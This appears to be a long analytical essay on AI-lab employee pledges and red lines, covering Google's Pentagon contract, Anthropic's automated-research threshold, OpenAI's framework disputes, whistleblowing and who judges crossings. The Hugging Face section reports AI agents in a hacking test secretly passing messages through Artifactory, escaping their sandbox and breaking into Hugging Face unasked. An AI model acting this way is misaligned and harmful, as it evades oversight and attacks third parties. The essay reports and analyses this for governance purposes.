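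In 2018, years before these contracts, Dean signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. So did Google DeepMind and Demis Hassabis, who led the company until August 2026. The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons, which the text describes as selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. Each person answered for their own conduct, as in the 2016 "Never Again" pledge, whose signatories refused to help build registries that would target people by religion. The 2018 pledge has no deadline or judge, and no provision for what a signatory should do if their employer starts supplying such weapons.

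Alex Turner was the research scientist behind the campaign against Google's ICE contracts, and he organised the letter to Dean. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he argues that the pledge Dean had signed required Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed away control of its AI. Once Google had signed, he thought anyone who had taken the pledge had three honest options: explain publicly why staying was consistent with it, explain why they no longer held it, or quit. Turner left on June 9.

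"Participate in" plainly covers an engineer who trains a model to pick targets for a drone, but it probably doesn't cover Dean, who co-led the development of Gemini, a general-purpose model. Google had also avoided the most obvious form of participation. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that, after an internal ethics review, the company withdrew in February from a $100 million contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones.

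"Support" is broader. Read narrowly, it means knowingly helping with a particular weapon, so Dean would have broken the pledge only if he knew that the military was using Gemini in one. But the work is classified, so he might never find out, and a supplier of general-purpose AI could hardly ever break the pledge. A broad reading would cover anyone who provides something useful to a military that wants autonomous weapons. That would include Dean, but also people who make the military's computer chips or run its payroll software, and few signatories can have meant that.

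On an intermediate reading, which seems closest to the pledge's purpose, a signatory supports these weapons by helping to supply a capability that could plausibly run them to a buyer who has not ruled them out, after giving up the means to prevent that use. Google's deal nearly fits this description. Even its advisory wording leaves a gap. The lawyer Amos Toh points out that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between identifying a target and firing. A weapon could therefore satisfy the contract's language and still be the kind that Dean had promised not to support.

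On that reading, Turner has a good case that Dean could not both keep leading Gemini and stay silent. The case is different for someone who stayed at Google but moved to a role such as medical research. They would no longer be improving the model that Google sells to the Pentagon, and the pledge doesn't forbid working for a company that others use to support weapons. Google DeepMind is in a weaker position than Dean because it signed as an organisation and builds the model.

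Turner's claim that Dean also had to threaten to quit beforehand has less basis in the text. The signatories promised not to support the weapons, but not to use their influence on their employers. It is also unknown whether Dean made such a threat. Turner infers that he did not from the lack of binding restrictions in the contract, but calls this a guess, and Google could have ignored a threat. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner also warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations.

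Dean does not appear to have answered Turner publicly. The closest thing to a reply is from February 25, before the deal, when he wrote that his position had not changed since he signed the pledge, according to AIDIRECTORY's *Google DeepMind scientist backs Anthropic limits in Pentagon dispute* (2026). On August 5, 100 days after signing the contract, Google announced that Dean was leaving.

Turner then added a note to his essay crediting Dean with honoring the pledge, but nothing public connects the two events. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that Pichai described the parting as friendly and that Dean was founding a startup with investment from Google. Dean may have been keeping his promise, or he may just have wanted to start a company. Several other Google employees did publicly give the Pentagon deal as their reason for resigning,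 according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). If signatories of a joint pledge left without publicly citing it, as Dean did, neither the lab nor their colleagues would know that the trigger had been met.

### Were public acts easier to judge?

| Condition | Could outsiders check it? | Deadline | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cancels its Maven contract | Yes | None | Anyone | Google let it expire |
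| Google never builds "warfare technology" | Only the published policy | None | Google | Narrower policy, dropped in 2025 |
| No Dragonfly launch without proper review | The launch, but not the review | The launch | Google's reviewers | Google ended the project first |
| Google tells Gebru who criticised her paper | No, but Gebru could | No fixed date | Gebru | Google refused, and the two sides disputed whether she had resigned |
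| OpenAI's directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman | Yes | "Imminently" | Each signatory | Largely met within two days |
| Google and OpenAI refuse the Pentagon's demands | Partly, from contract excerpts | Hegseth's, in effect | Nobody agreed on | Disputed |
| Dean does everything in his power | No | None | Nobody agreed on | Disputed |
| Google refuses all classified work | Yes | None | Anyone | Google signed the same day |
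| Google recognises the DeepMind unions | Yes | Ten days | Google, then the arbitration committee | Google refused, and the unions asked for a ballot |
| Signatories don't support autonomous weapons | Rarely | None | Each signatory | Disputed |

Conditions about a specific public act were much easier to settle because the act was visible. Employees and companies agreed, usually within days of the decision, on what had happened to the Maven contract, OpenAI's board, the classified work and the request for recognition. They did not agree in this way on any condition about what a technology was for or how someone would use it. Naming a person in the condition made little difference by itself, as the letter to Dean shows.

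But a clear condition was not enough for employees to win. The Maven letter and the April 2026 letter both asked Google to turn down a military contract, and Google's answer was easy to check each time. Google gave way in 2018, when about 5% of its roughly 85,000 employees had signed. It refused in 2026, when the 600 who signed were about 0.3% of a workforce that Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) puts at nearly 200,000.

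Other circumstances had also changed, and any of them could explain the different result even if the wording of employees' demands had no effect. The Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars. By 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists, which made organising harder, and that layoffs had weakened tech workers in general.

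Gebru and the OpenAI staff both threatened to leave unless managers took specific steps, and both got a prompt answer. Gebru acted alone, whereas more than 90% of OpenAI's staff had signed their letter and Microsoft had offered to hire them all. The staff could therefore leave without losing their livelihoods, and the board could not hope to replace them. They might well have won with a much vaguer demand, such as "leadership we can trust".

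It is therefore hard to tell whether a clear condition makes a company more likely to concede. None of these disputes combined a vague condition with overwhelming support, so the effect of clarity can't be separated from the effect of support. The sample is also small and comes from only two companies. Employees also tend to write clear conditions when a dispute is already about a single decision, such as a dismissal or a contract renewal, and those disputes might be easier to resolve however the demands are phrased.

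The cases support writing a trigger around the act that makes a feared use possible, as Google's employees did in April. Such a trigger causes more false alarms. A ban on all classified work would also have stopped Google from helping with missile defence, which Turner wanted to allow. He signed the letter only because he thought an imperfect line was better than none. A narrower trigger might be "my lab signs a contract that requires it to loosen its safety filters at a government's request". It would have covered Google's deal but apparently not OpenAI's. However, employees would need to see the contract, and Google never announced its deal internally. Turner learned of it from a group chat.

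## Whether employees can see that a line was crossed

Google's Pentagon contract was in the news within a day, so employees outside Turner's group chat soon learned of it too. But red-line crossings involving dangerous models would mostly happen inside the lab, and a signatory working a few desks away may not know about them.

| Event | Who sees it first | How everyone else might learn of it |
|---|---|---|
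| Policy change | The public | By comparing the two versions |
| Training run | One team, and whoever allocates computing power | All staff, if the lab opens the model for internal use; the public, if it releases the model |
| Evaluation result | One team, then executives | From a published report, often months later |
| Skipped safeguard | One team, or nobody | From an audit, an incident or a disclosure by the lab |
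| Board waiver | Executives and directors | From an announcement, if the lab makes one |

The public may never see the result of a training run. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than its top model, Mythos, and said it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Employees can see more than the public because Anthropic eventually opens some unreleased models to most of its staff. The day a model is opened to staff would be a usable trigger because nearly all signatories would notice it at once, but the lab would already have trained the model by then.

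Staff who read a published evaluation result often can't check it. In a review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Only someone with the individual answers could have caught that. Results are also weaker evidence when models suspect they are being tested, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that this is more common than the company believes.

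Nobody may notice when a safeguard is skipped. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. A pledge about missing safeguards would not have been triggered during those eleven months, and the signatories would have learned of the crossing only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

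A board waiver is even harder for employees to see. An Anthropic employee can ask whether the board and the trust approved a Risk Report, but does not attend the meeting.

A trigger that only one team can observe may still work if someone on that team has signed the pledge. But that person has to convince signatories on other teams that the line was crossed, usually with confidential evidence.

### How labs limit what their staff know

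The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened internal secrecy, partly out of concern that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had copied its models. Under a practice called "information tenting", employees could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues who were cleared for it. Employees working on the model that became o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before talking about it in shared areas of the office.

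OpenAI has also had an "insider risk" team. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* describes the team's job as keeping software details, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), from outsiders. Most signatories would want the lab to protect its weights from theft, but the same controls make it harder for an employee to confirm a worry about another team's work.

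Anthropic shares more than this with its staff, although since July it has only been required to show the unredacted Risk Report to 200 of them.

A reorganization can also scatter the evidence across teams. Calcalist reported that in 2026 OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which had studied extreme risks from its models, and gave other groups responsibility for areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Brockman said the change would integrate safety more deeply with model development. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, which is a reason to believe him. More engineers may now see some of the results. But a signatory who wants to know how close a model is to OpenAI's thresholds has to ask several teams instead of one.

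### The dismissals at OpenAI

Asking around can put an employee's job at risk. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

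On October 8 the three published a letter denying that they had leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press or done anything improper in their dealings with METR. Each also described the reason OpenAI had given them, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026):

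- Korbak said that the company objected to the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said that OpenAI complained of too much contact with outside safety organizations and implied a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denied.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

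OpenAI responded that all three had broken its information policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not disclosed what the violations were. In an internal memo that the company shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators inside the company. METR declined to comment.

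Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this who is right. Employees can lose their jobs for moving information outside approved procedures, even if they work on safety, if the company's account is accurate, or for doing what their jobs required if the researchers' account is. Either way, a pledge should not depend on one signatory collecting documents and passing them to the others.

In an earlier case, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks (Hemmadi, 2024, *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, and that the company had told him his memo about its poor security was the reason it was firing him and not just warning him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led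 to his departure.

### What Anthropic employees could have known in 2026

Even people inside a company can be unsure for a long time whether it has crossed a line, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. Anthropic can cross this threshold by either observing or expecting progress at twice the normal rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the normal rate as the fastest that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to the research.

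By July, Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had made each Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive, provided the new code was as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, that would not establish that the threshold had been crossed, because the threshold concerns progress in the models, which also depends on computing power.

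In its August 14 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

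For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It thought the public wording, "less than two", understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

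According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews between August 12 and October 29, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic's employees had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it.

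METR published its assessment on November 5. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

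Readers could check little of this. According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details to avoid speeding up its competitors. Many signatories would accept that reason, since they would not want to speed up rivals either. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR kept the right to disclose where a redaction mattered, so readers at least knew they were missing something.

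That same week, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed it. Her reading is reasonable, but METR compared Anthropic's progress with its rate in an earlier period, while the policy uses the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained. Progress was relatively slow for part of METR's earlier period, so double that rate might still fall short of the policy's threshold.

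On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

| Date | What the public could know | What an ordinary Anthropic employee could also know |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Staff were merging eight times as much code | How much the tools helped with their own work |
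| August 14 | Anthropic's public estimate was below two | Perhaps that the company had doubts, if the staff version of the report included them |
| October | Nothing new from METR or Anthropic | Colleagues felt about 12 times faster |
| November 5 | METR's estimate was about two | Some of the redacted evidence, if their job gave them access |
| November 10 | Anthropic expected to exceed the limit | Probably nothing more that would settle the matter |

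If the July models crossed the line, ordinary employees waited nearly four months for an outside body to call this plausible. They could not have observed the crossing Anthropic announced on November 10, because it was a change in what the company's leaders expected.

A pledge worded "when my lab's progress has doubled" would have left signatories arguing over METR's range. A pledge worded "when my lab declares that it has crossed its automated-research threshold" would have given them all the same date, November 10, but it would also have let management control that date and given it a reason to delay the declaration.

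### How much an alarm should count

Suppose staff have 1,000 occasions to wonder whether their lab has crossed a line, and it has on 50 of them (5%). Staff raise the alarm on 60% of the real crossings and on 10% of the other 950 occasions. That makes 30 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm has a 24% chance of being correct (30 / 125).

A second source changes this a great deal if it is independent, meaning its mistakes are unrelated to the staff's. The table starts from those 125 alarms and assumes the second source is as accurate as the staff.

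| What the second source does | Real crossings | Innocent occasions | Chance of a real crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has asked it yet | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| It independently raises the alarm too | 18 | 9.5 | 65% |
| It independently finds nothing wrong | 12 | 85.5 | 12% |
| It repeats the staff's alarm half the time, otherwise judges independently, and raises the alarm | 24 | 52.25 | 31% |
| It always repeats what the staff say | 30 | 95 | 24% |

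The colleague from the earlier example, whose cutoff is 20%, would stop work after one alarm. The visa holder, whose cutoff is 75%, would keep working even after two independent alarms. If acting together lowered that cutoff to 60%, two alarms would be enough for the visa holder to stop.

Requiring two alarms would give signatories much better grounds for stopping work, but it would also deter the lab less. Both sources would flag only 36% of real crossings (0.6 × 0.6), and both would raise a false alarm only 1% of the time. In the earlier formula for deterrence, crossing the line would therefore add 35% of *L* to the lab's expected losses, compared with 50% if one alarm were enough.

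In practice, sources are rarely independent. METR's estimate relied on Anthropic's data and on interviews with Anthropic's staff, so an error in the company's index could have misled both organizations. AP (2026) reported METR's finding the same day, which gave it a larger audience but did not make it more likely to be true. Similarly, if two engineers heard the same rumor at lunch, their two reports are no stronger evidence than one.

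### Checking a worry without leaking

An employee can sometimes find out whether a worry is reasonable without revealing anything confidential. The nonprofit OAISIS, which later became the AI Whistleblower Initiative, created a service called Third Opinion for this purpose. An employee would anonymously send a question that left out confidential details, and the organization would look for independent experts to answer it. For example, an engineer might ask whether a certain kind of test can rule out help with biological weapons, without mentioning the model or its score. The experts could say whether the worry made sense, but not whether the lab had done anything wrong. Drafters should confirm that the service still takes questions before naming it in a pledge.

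An employee whose concern depends on confidential facts is safer discussing it with a lawyer than with a colleague on another team. US trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This protection does not cover sharing the secret with fellow signatories.

Internal reporting lets someone with access look at the evidence. Anthropic has its own channel for suspected breaches of its policy, and SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report anonymously and to update them every month on the investigation. The company must also share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, although it can leave out anyone a report accuses. The employee who made the report may not be free to tell the other signatories what they learn from the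 updates.

SB 53 also forbids retaliation against these employees for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

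But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Most people who do capability work, who would be the ones to stop work, aren't covered. California's general whistleblower law protects them if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. A lab that breaks its published framework may violate SB 53, so an engineer could report that under the general law. An engineer who thinks the lab is being reckless within its framework has much less protection.

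The EU's rules cover more people. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects employees, contractors and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. They can report within the company or go straight to the authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a channel that accepts anonymous reports. The directive also shields them from liability for obtaining the information they report, unless they committed a separate crime to get it. That would help an employee accused of opening a file they weren't allowed to see, though an employee in San Francisco can't count on European law to protect their job. Authorities normally have three months to give feedback, and up to six in justified cases. The whole period between Anthropic's August report and its November announcement could pass while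 a signatory waited.

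## Who decides whether a line was crossed

An employee who reports a concern to the authorities may wait months for an answer, and that answer will address the law rather than the pledge, so signatories still need someone to decide whether a red line was crossed. They could each decide alone, hold a vote, elect a small panel, or rely on an outside evaluator, the lab's own board, or a court or regulator.

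In two disputes over OpenAI's safety framework in 2026, nobody outside the company had the job of deciding whether it had kept its word.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at that level. Misalignment here includes a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, the group argued that the release might also have broken the law.

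In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model combines high hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed that the model lacked it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

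The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do harm on its own initiative. But OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, it treated the model as "high" in cybersecurity without "definitive evidence" that it was, but treated it as lacking autonomy without a definitive test for that either. With equal caution about both, the safeguards would have been required even on OpenAI's own reading.

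The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the allegation appears to have followed. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under "Evading the rules". If OpenAI employees had pledged to act when the company released a model without required safeguards, they would have had two readings for ten months and no one to decide between them.

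### Was the Hugging Face break-in "Critical"?

OpenAI's framework gives two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards at this level "irrespective of deployment plans", so it doesn't matter that the company never meant to release the prototype that led the break-in.

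The models were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards and no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in May, AI agents in earlier training runs had discovered they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. In July, agents taking the test exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and, though nobody had told them to attack it, used leaked passwords and other unknown flaws to break in. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one machine to administrative access across several clusters.

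Calvin thought this looked "awfully like" the Critical level, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that a plain reading of the framework suggested the same. But Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* that Johnston also saw room for dispute, because "all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. That doubt affects only the first of the two definitions. The second fits the incident better, since the agents devised their own attack in pursuit of a general goal, though OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target.

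OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the classification. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said it would take the matter to its Safety and Security Committee and its internal Safety Advisory Group after its investigation. On August 7 it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the break-in, as "High," which is lower than "Critical." It doesn't appear to have published a classification for the prototype. On September 1 it called a different model, Astra, the first it was designating as Critical, which implies that it had not classified the prototype as Critical.

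Even deciding which models a pledge covers takes some judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that Astra was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face, but the technical report describes a third unreleased model that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. That model is from the same family as Astra but had different later training. If a pledge names Astra, someone has to decide whether it also covers such a closely related model.

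OpenAI did pause some of its work that summer, on grounds that shifted from one announcement to the next.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Ground it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July 20–25 | Stopped the ExploitGym test, then all training and use of the prototype | The break-in |
| August 7 | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| August 18 | Announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run | The break-in, the evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its research |
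| August 28 | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release | Further tests of Astra |

OpenAI told reporters on August 18 that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to harden the systems the company trains models on. These statements don't flatly contradict each other, but they make it hard to tell whether OpenAI stopped because its framework required it to.

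The framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. If the prototype was Critical, shutting it down in July arguably satisfied that promise, although the experts complained that the prototype had lacked the safeguards before then. If only Astra was Critical, the question is whether a partial pause counts as a halt, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that some Astra training and evaluations met the new rules and so did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, the standard it would be judged by.

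Public officials moved faster on this incident than on GPT-5.3-Codex. In an August 4 letter on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated. California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in mid-November, nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The lawsuit does not itself establish that these accusations are true.

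### Comparing the adjudicators

| Adjudicator | Access to evidence | Independence from the lab | Speed | Legitimacy among signatories | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each signatory | Mostly their own team's work | Low, because of pay and stock | Days, but not the same days | People trust their own judgement more than their colleagues' | Each faces it alone |
| A vote of signatories | Whatever they can lawfully share | Low | About a week | High | Spread thinly, if the ballot is secret |
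| An elected panel | Better, if its members come from several teams | Low | Days to weeks | High | Falls on a few people the lab could dismiss |
| An outside evaluator | Good, while the lab allows it | Moderate | Weeks to months | Probably high | The lab can end its access |
| The lab's board or trust | The best | Low for a board, higher for a trust | Days, if it wants to act | Low | Executives and investors |
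| A court or regulator | Can demand documents | High | Months to years | Mixed | Mainly political |

The adjudicators with the best access tend to be the least independent. A board can ask for any document, but it would often be judging a decision it had approved. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more distance from management, but it must also sign off on some Risk Reports, so it would be judging its own decisions if a pledge covered those approvals. A board that rules against management may also be replaced. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and had agreed to his return within five days.

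Good access to evidence doesn't guarantee good judgement. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. According to the technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Another internal team had noticed the message board in late May. These people had the evidence that outsiders lacked, but nobody had asked them to compare it with a red line.

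A regulator can compel a company to hand over evidence, which no evaluator or employee can do. But it will apply the law, and a pledge may cover conduct that is reckless but legal. California officials could win their case without a court deciding whether the prototype was Critical. Employees whose pledge depended on the judgment would probably still be waiting for it after OpenAI had replaced both models.

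Legitimacy matters because the adjudicator is asking people to risk their careers. The visa holder from the earlier examples might accept an unwelcome finding from a panel they helped elect, but not from an activist group with a record of criticizing the lab. A vote of all signatories would be the most representative method, and a secret ballot would let the visa holder vote honestly. But most voters would know little about the event, and those who knew the most might not be free to tell the others. The lab would probably hear of the vote and could campaign against a finding.

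Both OpenAI disputes were at least as much about what words meant as about what had happened. An evaluator could have read every file on GPT-5.3-Codex and still not known whether the framework required long-range autonomy as well as hacking ability. It therefore makes sense for an outside evaluator to establish the facts, as a named expert does in some commercial contracts, and for an elected panel to decide whether those facts fit the words of the pledge. The panel would need only what the evaluator published, which would protect its members from accusations of leaking confidential documents.

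### Evaluators inside the labs

Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators mostly saw what a lab chose to show them for one project. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

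OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organizations: METR, the evaluator Apollo Research, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

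| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Roughly what an employee can see | What the agreed scope covers |
| What they may publish | Reports that Anthropic can't veto | Independent findings |
| What the lab can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Can the lab slow them down? | It has no veto | It can request delays |

Neither announcement appears to give an evaluator any role in an employee pledge, and evaluators would have good reasons to refuse one. If their ruling stopped work at a lab, they would become part of a labor dispute, and other labs might hesitate to let them in. METR declined even to comment when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, METR's technical contact there. The comparison with bank examiners is also limited, because evaluators work inside labs only with the labs' consent, while a bank can't ask its examiners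 to leave. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

A pledge could use an evaluator's published findings without the evaluator's permission, but evaluators seldom publish a yes or a no. METR's estimate for Anthropic came with a range so wide that signatories could still disagree about whether a line was crossed. In the case of the break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, to assess the models' behavior, not whether the company had followed its framework. They published their findings on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

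Employees could instead ask each evaluator to include a few standard statements in every report, such as whether it saw everything it asked for and whether it knows of a promised safeguard that was not running. These statements would also be useful to investors and regulators, so an evaluator could make them without ruling on any pledge. Signatories could then adopt a particular answer as their trigger. However, a lab that learned of this might try to keep such questions out of the agreed scope, so a badly designed pledge could leave the public with less informative reports than before.

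### What a panel of five can and can't do

Suppose the signatories elect five colleagues, and each is right 70% of the time about whether a line was crossed. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right 84% of the time (31% for exactly three, 36% for exactly four and 17% for all five). The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. It grows with the size of the group, so with fifteen such members, the majority would be right 95% of the time.

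Employees at the same lab rarely make independent mistakes, because they look at the same evidence. Suppose the lab's data are misleading in one case out of five, and each member then has only a 20% chance of being right. In the other cases each member is right 82.5% of the time, so the average is still 70% (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 82.5%).

| Members | Majority is right, independent mistakes | Majority is right, shared evidence |
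|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 15 | 95% | 80% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

When panel members share the same evidence, adding members cannot raise the panel's accuracy above 80%, because nearly all of them are wrong whenever the data mislead them. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where, by the company's account, the leaders who handled the Artifactory outage on July 5 did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. If five of them had voted on whether the models were out of control, all five would probably have made the same mistake.

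A different source of evidence would have helped more than a larger panel. According to KQED, Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in without OpenAI's help, several days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. A panel that could hear from the victim of an incident would have at least one source outside the lab.

Sharing an employer causes a different problem, because it biases all the members in the same direction. All five would lose pay and stock in a stoppage, and they probably like and trust many of the people they are judging. If this lowers each member's chance of recognising a real crossing from 70% to 40%, a majority will recognise only 32% of crossings, fewer than any one member would alone. Signatories could reduce the problem by electing a former employee who has sold their stock, and by having members write down their views before they talk to one another.

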